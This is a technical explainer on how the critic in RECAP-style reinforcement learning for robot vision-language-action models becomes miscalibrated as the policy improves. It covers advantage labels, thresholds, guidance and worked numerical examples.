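# Critic miscalibration when robot foundation models learn from their own deployment

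## What is a robot's critic, and what would it mean for it to be miscalibrated?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Engineers usually train one on demonstrations, which are recordings of people steering a robot through a task by remote control. Since late 2025, several groups have also retrained their VLAs on data from the robots' own deployment, including both attempts the robot made alone and attempts in which a person stepped in. Much of that data is bad, so a second network, the critic (or value function), predicts how well an attempt will go from a given moment on. These predictions determine which recorded actions the VLA learns to copy.

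The weak point of this arrangement is that every retraining changes how the robot behaves, and therefore the outcomes the critic has to predict. A critic is miscalibrated when its predictions disagree with the average outcomes that a stated policy obtains. (A policy is whatever maps observations to actions, here the VLA.) Much of the difficulty lies in specifying which policy the predictions should be compared against.

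### Why copying people is not enough

*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) uses a VLA to control a cheap 3D-printed arm that moves a chess king between two squares, given an instruction such as "Move the king from e4 to a5". The VLA receives two camera views, the positions of the six joints, the instruction and the current stage of the move. It outputs an action chunk, a block of 50 joint targets at 15 per second, or a little over three seconds of motion. The arm executes 10 of them, then the model plans again. For the real arm, the model learned to reproduce the movements of one of the two researchers, who steered it through 261 moves, about half an hour of motion in total.

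Imitation of this kind gets a robot to succeed some of the time. *π*0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence's plain-language account of its own system, attributes the failures to compounding errors. A slightly misplaced gripper leads to a scene slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, which makes a larger mistake more likely, and so on until the attempt fails. The robot also learns to work at the pace of the people it copies. Training on recordings of the robot's own attempts (rollouts) doesn't help by itself, since a policy that copies its own past will repeat the same mistakes.

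Corrections help with part of this. An operator watches a rollout, takes over when something goes wrong and demonstrates how to recover, so the training data covers the situations the robot actually gets into. But the operator has to notice the mistake in time and correct it well. In *π*0.6*, the technical paper on the same company's system, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) add that taking over disrupts the motion, and that even expert operators can't reliably improve subtle things such as overall speed.

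That leaves the autonomous rollouts, which are a mix of good and bad. Learning from them raises a problem that reinforcement learning calls credit assignment. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that struggles to insert the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) into an espresso machine because it picked it up at the wrong angle several seconds earlier. Labeling the whole episode "failed" doesn't identify the grasp as the mistake. A critic is supposed to supply that detail.

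### Return, value and advantage

Reinforcement learning attaches a number, the reward, to each step of an episode. The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there to the end:

$$R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

Amin and colleagues use a very simple reward. Each step gives a reward of −1, a successful ending adds nothing, and a failed ending adds a large penalty. The return at any point in a successful rollout is therefore minus the number of steps left.

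The value of a situation is the average return over all the ways in which the episode might continue, if a particular policy $\pi$ stays in control:

$$V^{\pi}(o_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_t \mid o_t\right]$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. The critic is a learned approximation of this function. Some critics take an action, or a whole action chunk, as a second input and predict the return that follows if the robot executes it; the usual symbol for those is $Q$.

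Suppose a robot has a T-shirt half folded. Nine times out of ten, its policy finishes in 300 more steps, for a return of −300. Otherwise it fails, and the penalty brings the return to −1,300. The value of the half-folded state is the average of these returns weighted by their probabilities, 0.9 × (−300) + 0.1 × (−1,300) = −400, even though no single episode returns −400.

An action's advantage is how much better things turned out than the critic expected. Over a window of $N$ steps the estimate is

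$$A = r_t + \dots + r_{t+N-1} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

After pre-training, Amin and colleagues set $N$ to 50. If the robot starts with the half-folded shirt at −400, makes a clean fold in 50 steps, and the critic now predicts −330, the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = +20, because the robot spent 50 steps and came 70 steps closer to the end. If it fumbles a sleeve and the prediction only rises to −390, the advantage is −40. A prediction of −350 would mean the robot did exactly as well as expected.

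The advantage label is positive if the advantage is above a threshold and negative otherwise. In RECAP, the training recipe of Amin and colleagues, the VLA trains on all the data and receives this label as an extra input, but not the critic's number. It then runs with the label set to positive.

### A success label, a reward model and a critic

Three different things in this field all answer to the description "tells you how well the robot is doing", and papers slide between them.

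A success label is a person's verdict on an episode, given once, after the episode ends. The later conference version of the RECAP paper, *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), describes annotators who check criteria specific to each task, such as the quality and placement of a fold, or whether a stacked box is stable and undamaged. The researchers then combine these checks into one yes or no.

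A reward model is a network that scores behaviour. *RoboReward* (2026) describes one that scores the progress of a robot's attempt from 1 to 5. Its developers chose this scale because people can annotate it more consistently than a continuous one. A half-folded shirt should get roughly the same score no matter who is folding it.

A critic's correct prediction depends on which policy is acting. An expert will finish a half-folded shirt quickly and a clumsy policy may ruin it, so the correct predictions differ even though the image is the same. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) explains that when the target is expected return, "the policy becomes part of its meaning". A critic's prediction may therefore rightly stay high after the robot drops something, provided the policy is good at picking it up again, whereas a progress score should fall at that moment.

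One pipeline can contain both kinds of model. In *Grana* (2026), a progress model scores each state, the change in score over an action chunk becomes the reward, and the training algorithm learns separate $Q$ and $V$ functions from those rewards. The progress model can be accurate while the critic is wrong, or the reverse. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the same separation for language models, where the reward model stays fixed during training to keep the objective constant, while the critic keeps training because the policy does.

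There is one case in which the distinction nearly vanishes. If the only reward is 1 for success at the very end, with no discount on later rewards, then the expected return simply is the probability of success. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points this out about its own reward model, and still keeps that model separate from the critic inside the learning algorithm. (A probability of success is always somebody's probability of success, so I would count such a model as half a critic already.)

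### Where the critic gets its right answers

Nobody ever observes a value, only returns of single episodes, so the training needs a stand-in for the right answer.

The most direct way to train the critic is with Monte Carlo targets, where it learns to predict, for each recorded frame, the return that the episode went on to obtain. In the T-shirt example, nine such frames have the target −300 and the tenth has −1,300, so a critic that fits them all as well as it can predicts −400. RECAP uses this method. Its advantage is that the critic's own mistakes never enter its targets. Amin and colleagues call the estimator "simple and highly reliable" but acknowledge that it can fall short of a $Q$-function with bootstrapped targets. The targets are noisy because each one is affected by every chance event between that frame and the end of the episode. They also depend on the recorded episode running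 to a meaningful end, and Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *ALOE* that real robot data often comes in fragments, interrupted by safety stops and human takeovers.

A bootstrapped target looks only a short way ahead and lets the critic's own prediction stand in for the rest. With the clean fold above, the target for the first frame would be −50 − 330 = −380, and training would nudge the old prediction of −400 towards it. This is temporal-difference learning, and it can join fragments: a good ending from one episode raises the predictions for a beginning recorded in another. The price is that an error in the later prediction leaks into the earlier one. Yang and colleagues cite the "deadly triad", the known tendency of learning to go unstable when it combines bootstrapping, data from other policies and a neural network approximator. The method also forces a choice about which action follows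 at the later state. Their two versions of the target are

$$r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_t + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\left[Q(s_{t+1}, a')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the robot's observation and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1 that shrinks later rewards. The left-hand target uses the next action in the recording, so the critic learns to predict the rewards of whoever made the recording. The right-hand target samples the next action from the current policy $\pi$, so the critic learns to predict that policy's rewards, at least where the data covers the actions $\pi$ would take.

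### Four tests of a critic

A critic has to be tested directly, because an improvement in the robot's performance isn't enough to show that the critic is accurate. *RoboReward* reports a strong positive correlation between the accuracy of reward models and the performance of policies that learn from them. But *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy's result also depends on exploration, policy architecture, how researchers reset the scene and the environment's dynamics, so a better policy doesn't establish that the reward faithfully measured progress. It adds that a score can be useful for weighting or filtering data without meaning anything on an absolute scale. Both works concern reward models, but I see no reason why critics should be exempt. There are at least four things to test in a critic.

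Calibration compares predicted returns with average returns. To check it, one collects held-out episodes (ones not used to train the critic), gathers all the frames where the critic predicted, say, about −400, and checks whether the returns from those frames average −400. Papers more often report the error on individual episodes, which is easier to compute but harder to interpret. Kripner and Straka found an error of 205 control steps on held-out episodes, nearly 14 seconds of robot time. Even a flawless critic would have some of this error. The T-shirt critic that correctly predicts −400 misses by 100 steps on each success and by 900 on each failure, an average of 180. The chess critic's error is similarly lopsided, at 106 steps on successful episodes and 375 on failed ones. A single error figure doesn't show how much of the 205 is miscalibration and how much comes from unpredictable events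 such as a chess piece toppling.

A critic ranks well if its predictions put episodes in the right order, whatever their scale. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the critic gave a higher prediction to a randomly chosen successful episode than to a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Kripner and Straka measured 0.85 on held-out episodes four seconds in, before the arm has grasped the king. Testing this early makes the result more informative, because ranking episodes would be easy once the king was lying on its side.

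The advantage label is the only part of the critic's output that reaches a policy like RECAP's, so whether the label has the right sign is arguably the most important test of the critic. It is also the hardest to run, because measuring an action's true advantage requires returning to the same state many times, letting the policy continue with and without that action, and comparing the average results. This is possible in a simulator but not with a real shirt. Papers can more easily report how often the critic labels frames positive. In the chess study, it did so for 72% of the frames from successful rollouts and 48% of the frames from failed ones. Some of the positive labels in failed rollouts may be correct, since a rollout that ends with a toppled king may contain a good approach, and a critic that labeled every frame of it negative would fail to assign credit, which is its purpose. But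 the figure doesn't show whether the critic picked the right 48%.

The last test is whose returns the critic predicts. Yang and colleagues distinguish the current policy, which is being trained, from the data policy, the mixture of older policies, human operators and recent rollouts that produced the actions in the dataset. A Monte Carlo critic learns the returns of the data policy. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their critic initially predicts the returns of human demonstrations and, over later rounds of data collection, shifts toward a weighted combination of those returns and the learned policy's.

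### How the tests come apart

A critic that is too optimistic by exactly 100 steps everywhere is badly calibrated. For the T-shirt, it predicts −300 where the truth is −400, and −230 where the truth is −330. But the advantage of the clean fold is still −50 − 230 + 300 = +20, because the extra 100 is added once and subtracted once. The ranking doesn't change either. This critic therefore gives the correct labels, except that a few may be wrong in the last $N$ steps of an episode, where the error doesn't cancel if the real ending replaces the second prediction.

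Whether the extra 100 cancels depends on the formula. During pre-training, Amin and colleagues use an estimate that takes less computation: the full return of the episode minus a single prediction. The extra 100 doesn't cancel here, so every advantage falls by 100. If the threshold were fixed at zero, many good actions would count as negative. But they set the threshold for each task so that about 30% of the demonstration data counts as positive, so the threshold also falls by 100 and the same actions count as positive.

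Errors of scale are worse. A critic that outputs exactly half the true value still ranks every state correctly, so its AUC is as good as a perfect critic's. But the clean fold's advantage becomes −50 − 165 + 200 = −15, and a threshold of zero gives it the wrong label. A percentile threshold would fix this case too, since halving preserves the order of the advantages over windows of equal length. It can't fix errors that differ between parts of the task. If the critic is 100 steps too optimistic while the shirt lies flat but correct once the fold is made, the clean fold's advantage is −50 − 330 + 300 = −80, and the robot would learn that folding is a mistake.

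Conversely, a critic can be right on average and useless for labelling. Suppose a critic's output depends only on the type of garment and the time elapsed. Ten seconds into folding any T-shirt, it predicts the average return for T-shirts at that point, and it does the same for dress shirts, which mostly fail. Its predictions match the averages, and it ranks successes above failures rather well because most successes are T-shirts. But over any second its prediction changes by the same amount for every T-shirt, so a clean fold and a fumbled sleeve get identical advantages. I suspect milder versions of this are common. In the chess task, the arm is steeply folded near its base and almost fully extended at the far ranks, so part of the 0.85 AUC could come from recognising hard squares rather than bad reaching, and the AUC alone doesn't separate the two.

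A critic can also pass the other three tests for a policy that nobody runs any more. Suppose the older policies usually dropped a cup when they held it by the rim, but the current one never does and saves time that way. A critic fitted to the older rollouts assigns the rim grasp a low value. That value and the resulting negative label were correct for the older policies, but the label now trains the current policy to avoid its best move. Fresh rollouts of the current policy would show that the value is too low. Checking the critic against the data policy is less straightforward because, as Yang and colleagues observe, that mixture of old checkpoints and human takeovers doesn't correspond to any single policy that could be run on a robot.

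## How does RECAP turn deployment experience into advantage labels?

RECAP stands for "RL (reinforcement learning) with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". Physical Intelligence published it in November 2025 as the training method for its VLA π\*0.6, and presented a revised paper at the Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS) conference in July 2026. Several outside groups have since rebuilt the method from the paper, but their versions differ in places, partly because the paper doesn't fully specify some settings and describes one of them, the labelling threshold, in two incompatible ways.

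### The order of operations

RECAP begins with pre-training, before deployment. Amin and colleagues train a critic on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and various robots. They then use the critic to label the demonstrated actions and train the VLA on the result. This produces a general critic and a general policy.

They then pick one task, such as folding T-shirts and shorts, and fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of it. For this stage they give every action a positive label, which makes it ordinary imitation. (The algorithm listing in the November paper has the critic assigning labels here too, contrary to the text. The listing in the RSS version agrees with the text.) The rounds then begin:

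1. The robot attempts the task many times, and a person marks each episode as a success or a failure. In some episodes an operator also watches and takes over when something goes wrong.
2. The researchers fit the critic to everything they have collected for the task so far, including the demonstrations.
3. They use the critic to give each recorded action an advantage label. Corrections skip this and always count as positive.
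4. They train the VLA on all the data, with the label as an extra input, and the new policy collects the next batch.

Data accumulates across rounds, but both networks restart from their pre-trained checkpoints each time. Each round of the T-shirt and shorts task adds 300 autonomous episodes from four robots and no corrections. Each round of the cardboard box task adds 600 autonomous episodes and 360 with interventions. The espresso task had a single round, with 414 autonomous episodes and 429 with corrections. According to the RSS version of Amin and colleagues, each fine-tuning round takes about 200 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, and the range is 20 to 520 hours.

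The policy runs without the critic. It receives the fixed text "Advantage: positive" along with its instruction, and nothing checks during the run whether its actions have positive advantage.

### What the critic learns to predict

The reward, as before, is −1 per step, 0 at a successful ending and $-C_{\text{fail}}$ at a failed one. The paper gives no number for $C_{\text{fail}}$, only the requirement that it be large enough for failed episodes to have low values. RLinf, an open-source training framework, has published its own implementation, and its documentation, RLinf's *RECAP*, lists a default penalty of 300.

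One critic has to serve tasks of very different lengths, so Amin and colleagues divide the returns by the maximum episode length of each task. Every value then lies between −1 and 0, where 0 means the task is complete. They also cut this range into 201 bins and turn the prediction into a classification problem. For each frame, the critic outputs a probability for every bin, and the training target is the bin that contains the return the episode actually went on to obtain. The loss is the cross-entropy

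$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{o_t \in \tau} H\big(R^B_t(\tau),\, p_\phi(V \mid o_t, \ell)\big)\Big]$$

where $\tau$ is an episode from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $\ell$ is the instruction and $R^B_t$ is the binned return. In practice, the loss for one frame is minus the logarithm of the probability that the critic gave to the correct bin. To get a single number back, one multiplies each bin's value by its probability and adds up the results. For the half-folded T-shirt that usually needs 300 more steps and fails one time in ten, a well-fitted critic would put 90% on the bin for 300 steps and 10% on the bin for failure. RECAP uses only the average, so a state with a safe, slow future and one with a fast, risky future can look identical to the rest of the pipeline.

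The scale is coarse compared with the differences the critic has to detect. The robots run at 50 control steps per second, and the T-shirt task has a limit of 200 seconds. If the longest episode lasts the full 200 seconds, the range from −1 to 0 covers 10,000 steps, and each bin covers 50 steps, or one second. Under the same assumption, a bin covers three seconds in box assembly, which has a limit of 600 seconds. The critic's prediction can fall between bins because it is an average over them, but a second of good work on the T-shirt task changes the correct prediction by only about half a percent of the scale.

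Failures take up much more of the value scale. Suppose the T-shirt policy is 2,000 steps from finishing and a failure sits at the bottom of the scale, 10,000 steps down. One extra percentage point of failure risk then lowers the value by 0.01 × (10,000 − 2,000) = 80 steps, which is longer than the one-second window over which RECAP measures an advantage. These figures are calculated from the task's limits, not measured, but they suggest that many labels will depend more on small changes in the critic's estimate of failure risk than on how fast the robot moved.

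The critic has the same design as the VLA but a smaller vision-language backbone, with 670 million parameters instead of 4 billion. The researchers initialise it from Gemma 3, Google's family of open models. The critic's inputs are the current observation and the instruction. Amin and colleagues assume that one observation describes the situation completely, and acknowledge that this is a simplification. If two portafilters look the same from outside but only one contains properly tamped coffee, the critic can at best predict the average for both.

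### Why overfitting would erase the labels

Amin and colleagues mix a small amount of image and text data from the web into the critic's training to keep the critic from overfitting. Preventing overfitting is important here because the critic labels the same episodes it has just trained on.

Suppose a critic has memorised its training episodes, so its training loss is very low. At every frame of a successful episode, it predicts exactly how many steps remain. Over any 50 steps its prediction falls by 50, matching the steps taken, so every advantage is zero. The same happens in a failed episode, because the critic predicts the failure from the first frame. The threshold then separates frames only by residual noise, but if it is set to mark a fixed share of the data positive, it will still produce that share of positive labels.

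A critic can memorise its training episodes. This happened to Kripner and Straka's chess critic, which had the same 3-billion-parameter backbone as their policy. After two training passes over the data, it did no better than chance on new episodes.

Amin and colleagues' direct evidence about the critic consists of plots of its predictions over a handful of episodes, shown beside the matching camera frames. They don't report its error on held-out episodes. In one plot, the prediction drops when the left arm swings up and crumples a folded shirt, then recovers as the robot refolds the shirt. In another, it drops when a robot tips over the water filter in a refrigerator. The plots show that the critic can react to an obvious mistake within an episode, but not how often it reacts when nothing has gone wrong. A critic that had fully memorised an episode would not react to a mistake in it.

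### Why the critic uses Monte Carlo targets

Because the target is the return of the recorded episode, training is ordinary classification and needs no second network to supply targets. Amin and colleagues say this method still allowed a substantial improvement over imitation. They report no comparison with a critic trained on bootstrapped targets, so their claim that the estimator is reliable rests on their experience with the whole system.

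Both versions of the paper concede that a $Q$-function could do better and add that RECAP could switch to one later. The concession covers two limits of RECAP's current critic. The critic predicts the returns of the data policy, so it can't estimate from the same recordings what a better policy would obtain. It also takes no action as input, so it gives no estimate for a movement that nobody has tried. RECAP can only sort the actions in its dataset, and the paper acknowledges that finding new ones depends on randomness in the policy and on human interventions.

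### Fifty steps of progress

The advantage formula is easier to read in terms of time. Write $n(o)$ for the predicted number of steps remaining, which is minus the critic's value before scaling. During fine-tuning, the advantage of an action at step $t$ is then

$$A = n(o_t) - n(o_{t+50}) - 50$$

as long as the episode doesn't end within the window. Suppose the critic predicts 400 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 340. The robot used 50 steps and came 60 steps closer to the end, so the advantage is 400 − 340 − 50 = +10. Had the second prediction been 360, the value would still have risen, from −400 to −360, but the advantage would be −10. The announcement by Amin and colleagues glosses over this difference by describing the advantage as the "change in value".

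The last term is −50 for every window in the middle of an episode, so it doesn't affect how those windows rank against each other. Two predictions by the critic therefore determine almost every label, and the person's verdict on the episode affects those labels only through what the critic learned from it.

In pre-training, Amin and colleagues use an estimate that takes less compute, the episode's full return minus one prediction. (The printed formula sums rewards from the start of the episode instead of from the current step, presumably by mistake.) Running the critic during VLA training adds 5–10% to the training time, according to the RSS version. With this estimate, the actual outcome has a large influence on each label, which protects against some of the critic's errors, but everything that happens later in the episode also affects the label. A clean grasp can get a negative label because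 the robot fumbled a sleeve two minutes later. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has higher variance but say that it works well empirically with large and diverse data.

### Two descriptions of the threshold

The appendix of the November paper describes the threshold by the share of data it labels positive. In pre-training, the target is about 30% of each task's demonstration data, which Amin and colleagues estimate on a random sample of 10,000 data points. In fine-tuning, they generally aim for about 40% of the rollouts from each round. For T-shirts and shorts they aim for about 10%, because imitation already produces a policy that succeeds often but works slowly, and a stricter threshold reserves the positive label for the fastest stretches.

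The main text gives a different rule for pre-training, setting the threshold for each task at the "30% percentile of values predicted by the value function". This is a strange threshold for advantages, which are a different quantity from values. If a task's predicted values were spread evenly between −0.5 and 0, their 30th percentile would be −0.35. On a scale of 10,000 steps, an action would then count as negative only if the episode took over a minute longer than predicted, so nearly all actions would be labeled positive. Replacing "values" with "advantages" doesn't reconcile the two rules either, since 70% of the data lies above a 30th percentile.

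The discrepancy remains in the conference paper, where Amin and colleagues define the threshold as the "30th percentile of predicted values". The appendix is probably the better guide to what they ran, because it gives the sample size, separate figures for the two stages and a reason for the exception. Outside groups also interpret the method as the appendix describes it. *DistAL* attributes to π\*0.6 a threshold that makes 30% of the labels positive, and RLinf marks the top 30% by advantage as positive, with a window of 10 steps. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which applies the method to humanoid robots in shops, uses a window of 25 steps and makes 40% positive. Their agreement shows how others understand the recipe but can't confirm what Physical Intelligence's code does.

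The choice of threshold changes what the policy learns to imitate. When 70% of the data is labeled positive, the label mainly screens out the worst actions, while at 10% it picks out exceptional ones. The RSS paper lists the threshold, the bins and the treatment of corrections as practical choices that "may not be optimal", and says more systematic sensitivity studies would be valuable.

Any rule of this kind also fixes the share of positive labels in advance. Even a critic that output random numbers would mark 40% of the rollout data positive, so the overall share is not evidence that the critic works. A positive label also doesn't mean that an action was good in absolute terms, because the 40% of actions that the critic rates highest are labeled positive even after a round in which the robot did badly.

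### How the policy uses the label

The label enters the VLA as text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The VLA first generates the next sub-task as text, such as picking up the coffee cup, and then generates the movements for it. Amin and colleagues insert the label between these two steps, so it influences the movements but not the choice of sub-task.

The training objective asks one network to imitate the data both with and without the label:

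$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I_t, o_t, \ell)\big]$$

where $I_t$ is the label and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. In practice, the researchers leave the label out of a random 30% of training examples, which has the same effect and removes the need to tune $\alpha$. This is label dropout. (The VLA generates continuous movements by flow matching, which starts from random noise and refines it into an action in several steps. Its exact likelihood isn't available, so a related loss takes the place of the logarithm.)

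RECAP differs from filtering mainly by keeping negative examples in the training data. The network still learns from a failed fold what bunched-up cloth looks like, and it learns to associate the movements that led there with the word "negative". RLinf by default treats negative examples as unlabelled, so its policy learns from the positive examples and from the data as a whole, without a separate "negative" label. After one round on a single task from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, RLinf reports that success rose from 48.8% to 66.5%, starting from a deliberately weak policy and 4,096 rollouts. Its documentation recommends monitoring the critic's rank correlation on held-out episodes but gives no result for it, so the experiment is evidence only about the policy, not the critic.

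Amin and colleagues also tested whether conditioning the policy on the advantage label uses the critic well. On the T-shirts and shorts task, they compared RECAP with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates actions more or less strongly depending on their advantage, and with a version of PPO, a standard algorithm that pushes the policy directly towards actions with high advantages. All three used the same robot data. RECAP had by far the highest throughput. Weighted regression reached a reasonable success rate but produced slower policies, while PPO performed poorly even with the very tight limit it needed on how much the policy could change. Since weighted regression used advantages from the same critic, its lower throughput must come from how it uses them, but the comparison doesn't show how good those advantages were.

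### What the improvement guarantee assumes

The theoretical case for conditioning comes from a result that Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) proved in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*. Take a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and reweight its actions by any function $f$ that is never negative and never falls as the advantage rises:

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\, f\big(A^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(o, a)\big)$$

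The new policy $\hat{\pi}$ then obtains at least as high an expected return as the reference. The core of the argument is short. In any state, the reference policy's own advantages average to zero, because the value is by definition the average over its actions. After the reweighting, the average advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[A] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[f(A)\,A]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[f(A)]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(f(A), A\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[f(A)]} \ge 0$$

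since a quantity can't have a negative covariance with a non-decreasing function of itself. And by a classic result that Frans and colleagues cite, a policy whose average advantage is non-negative over the states it visits does at least as well as the reference overall.

RECAP's label is the simplest such function, equal to 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. Suppose that at some point in a fold the reference policy uses a firm grasp 20% of the time, with an advantage of +40, and a loose grasp 80% of the time, with an advantage of −10. The average advantage is 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 10 = 0, as it should be. With a threshold of zero, only the firm grasp is labeled positive, so the conditioned policy always uses it and gains 40 steps on average. If the critic swaps the two advantages, the conditioned policy always uses the loose grasp and does 10 steps worse than the reference policy. The guarantee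 doesn't rule this out because it applies to the reference policy's true advantages, not to a critic's estimates of them.

Even a perfect critic wouldn't fully satisfy the condition, because the theorem uses an action's average advantage, while RECAP measures the advantage over one recorded window, which is partly luck. Suppose a steady fold always has an advantage of +5, while a quick flick of the sleeve has +40 half the time and −70 the other half, for an average of −15. With the threshold at zero, all of the steady folds and half of the flicks are labelled positive, which still favours the steady fold. With the threshold at +20, only flicks are labelled positive. A strict threshold can thus teach the policy to prefer a risky action that is worse on average, even when the critic is perfect. The policy for T-shirts and shorts had the strictest threshold and still succeeded more than 90%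 of the time, so such risky actions can't have dominated there. Amin and colleagues don't report a test for milder cases.

The guarantee is also relative to the reference policy, which in RECAP is a mixture of everything in the dataset, made up of the demonstrations, the older policies and the latest one. If the latest policy is much better than that mixture, a new policy could improve on the mixture and still be worse than the latest policy. This is a practical concern because RECAP restarts training from the pre-trained checkpoint, so the new policy inherits the latest one's skills only through the data.

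Finally, the theorem holds only if the reweighted policy exists in every state. RECAP has one threshold per task, so in some routine stages, such as carrying a finished shirt to the stack, hardly any window may go better than expected by enough to be labeled positive. The network is always given the positive label at run time, so in those stages it has to extrapolate from other stages. The first fine-tuning used all-positive demonstrations, but this doesn't help because later policies start again from the pre-trained model.

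### Turning up the label

Bayes' rule provides a way to strengthen the effect of the label after training. How much more likely an action becomes once the label is positive, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, o) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)$, is proportional to the chance that the action earns a positive label. The improved policy can therefore take the form

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid o, \ell) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o, \ell) \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, o, \ell)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o, \ell)}\right)^{\beta}$$

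With $\beta = 1$, the default for Amin and colleagues, this is just the policy with the label set to positive. Higher values exaggerate the label's effect. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, comes from image generation. At each refinement step, the network computes the movement with and without the label, then moves further in the direction of the difference. Label dropout makes this possible because it trains the same network on both versions. Frans and colleagues drop the label from 10% of examples, and RLinf drops it from 10% of positive examples.

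In the same two-grasp example, suppose the labels are imperfect, so that the firm grasp is labeled positive in 60% of its recordings and the loose one in 10%. Without a label, the policy grips firmly 20% of the time. Conditioning on the positive label raises this to 60%, and guidance with $\beta = 2$ raises it to 90%. If the critic had swapped the two labeling rates, the positive label would reduce firm grasps from 20% to 4%, and guidance would reduce them to under 1%. Guidance amplifies wrong labels as much as correct ones because it adds no information about which grasp is better.

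Frans and colleagues fix the threshold at zero and adjust the strength of guidance at run time, which avoids retraining for each setting. They note that with a strict yes-or-no label, the strength shouldn't matter in theory, since 1 and 0 stay the same when raised to any positive power, but it did in their experiments. Amin and colleagues prefer to adjust the threshold. They found that strong guidance pushes movements to the edge of what the policy has learned, which can make the robot overly aggressive. When they do use guidance, they keep $\beta$ between about 1.5 and 2.5.

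## How can an improving policy make its critic wrong?

Between rounds of RECAP, the robot gets faster, fails less often and gets into different situations. Each of these changes alters the returns that a correct critic should predict. RECAP refits the critic before labeling any data, which avoids the basic error of judging the new policy with a critic that describes only an earlier one. But the refit also uses data from every earlier policy, so part of that error can remain.

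The cases below are thought experiments. Any number without a named source is an assumption or a calculation. The cases show how large an error could get, but not how often it occurs in real robots.

### When the robot gets faster

Suppose the old policy needed 400 steps to finish from some point in a fold and the new one needs 300, or 75% as many. Gains of this size are realistic. Amin and colleagues report that throughput on T-shirts and shorts rose by 50% over two rounds. If speed alone explained this, each attempt would take two thirds as long as before.

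In 50 steps, the new policy makes as much progress as the old policy made in 50 / 0.75 ≈ 67 steps. A stale critic therefore gives the new policy's average action an advantage of 67 − 50 = +17, when the correct value is zero. If the threshold is fixed at zero, some below-average actions also get a positive label. For example, an action 10 steps worse than the new policy's average makes progress that would take the new policy 40 steps and the old policy 53, so the stale critic gives it an advantage of 53 − 50 = +3.

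A percentile threshold removes this error if the speed-up is uniform. Every stale advantage then equals the correct one divided by 0.75, plus 17, so the order of the actions doesn't change and the top 40% contains the same actions.

This works only if the percentile compares the new policy's actions with each other. RECAP aims to label a share of each round's rollouts positive, but *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which adapts RECAP as a baseline on 96 robots, sets the threshold at the 70th percentile of the whole dataset. Suppose each policy supplies half the frames, and a stale critic's advantages have a standard deviation of 20 steps within each half. The rule would then label about 44% of the new policy's frames positive and 16% of the old one's. The label would partly reflect which policy was acting rather than how good the action was for that policy, though favouring the faster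 policy does no obvious harm.

An uneven speed-up is harder to correct. Suppose the old policy spent 200 steps on each half of the task, and the new one spends 100 on the first half and still 200 on the second. The total is again 75% of the old time. In the first half, 50 steps now cover what took 100 before, so the stale critic gives the average action there an advantage of +50. In the second half, the average is still zero. If actions within each half differ by much less than 50 steps, every first-half frame ranks above every second-half frame. The first half makes up a third of the new frames, so if 40% of frames are labeled positive, those are all of the first half and only the best tenth of the second. The policy would learn to imitate even its mistakes in the first half, and it would have very few positive examples from the second half, where it could still save time.

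Refitting the critic on fresh rollouts alone removes the whole shift. Refitting on equal numbers of old and new episodes removes less than half of it, because the slower policy leaves four frames at each point of the task for every three from the faster one and so has more weight in the average. If the old policy has 400 steps to go and the new one has 300, the best single prediction is (4 × 400 + 3 × 300) / 7 ≈ 357. For the uniform speed-up, the new policy's average action then gets an advantage of about +10 instead of +17. The problem affects any critic whose targets count time. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* notes that RynnValue learns its targets from timestamps, so they depend on pauses and the completion cutoff as well as speed.

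Detecting the shift takes little extra work. If a critic is calibrated for a policy, the advantages of that policy's own actions average zero at every stage of the task. One can run last round's critic on the new rollouts before refitting it, while those episodes are still held out, and average the advantages by stage. An average of +17 at every stage suggests a uniform change, while +50 in earlier stages and zero in later ones suggests an uneven change. A lower failure risk also raises the average, so it helps to compare predicted and actual remaining steps on successful episodes too.

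Ranking tests can miss all of these errors. *RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark for robot value models, uses value-order correlation, which measures whether predictions rise in the right order during a successful attempt. The score doesn't depend on whether the size of the predictions is calibrated, so a critic that overstates every remaining time by a third can still get a perfect score.

### When old attempts stay in the average

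Suppose the old policy succeeded 50% of the time from a certain state and the new one succeeds 90% of the time. A critic trained to predict success on equal amounts of data from both will predict 70%, which is 20 points too low for the current policy. The training worked correctly, because 70% is the average success rate in the data.

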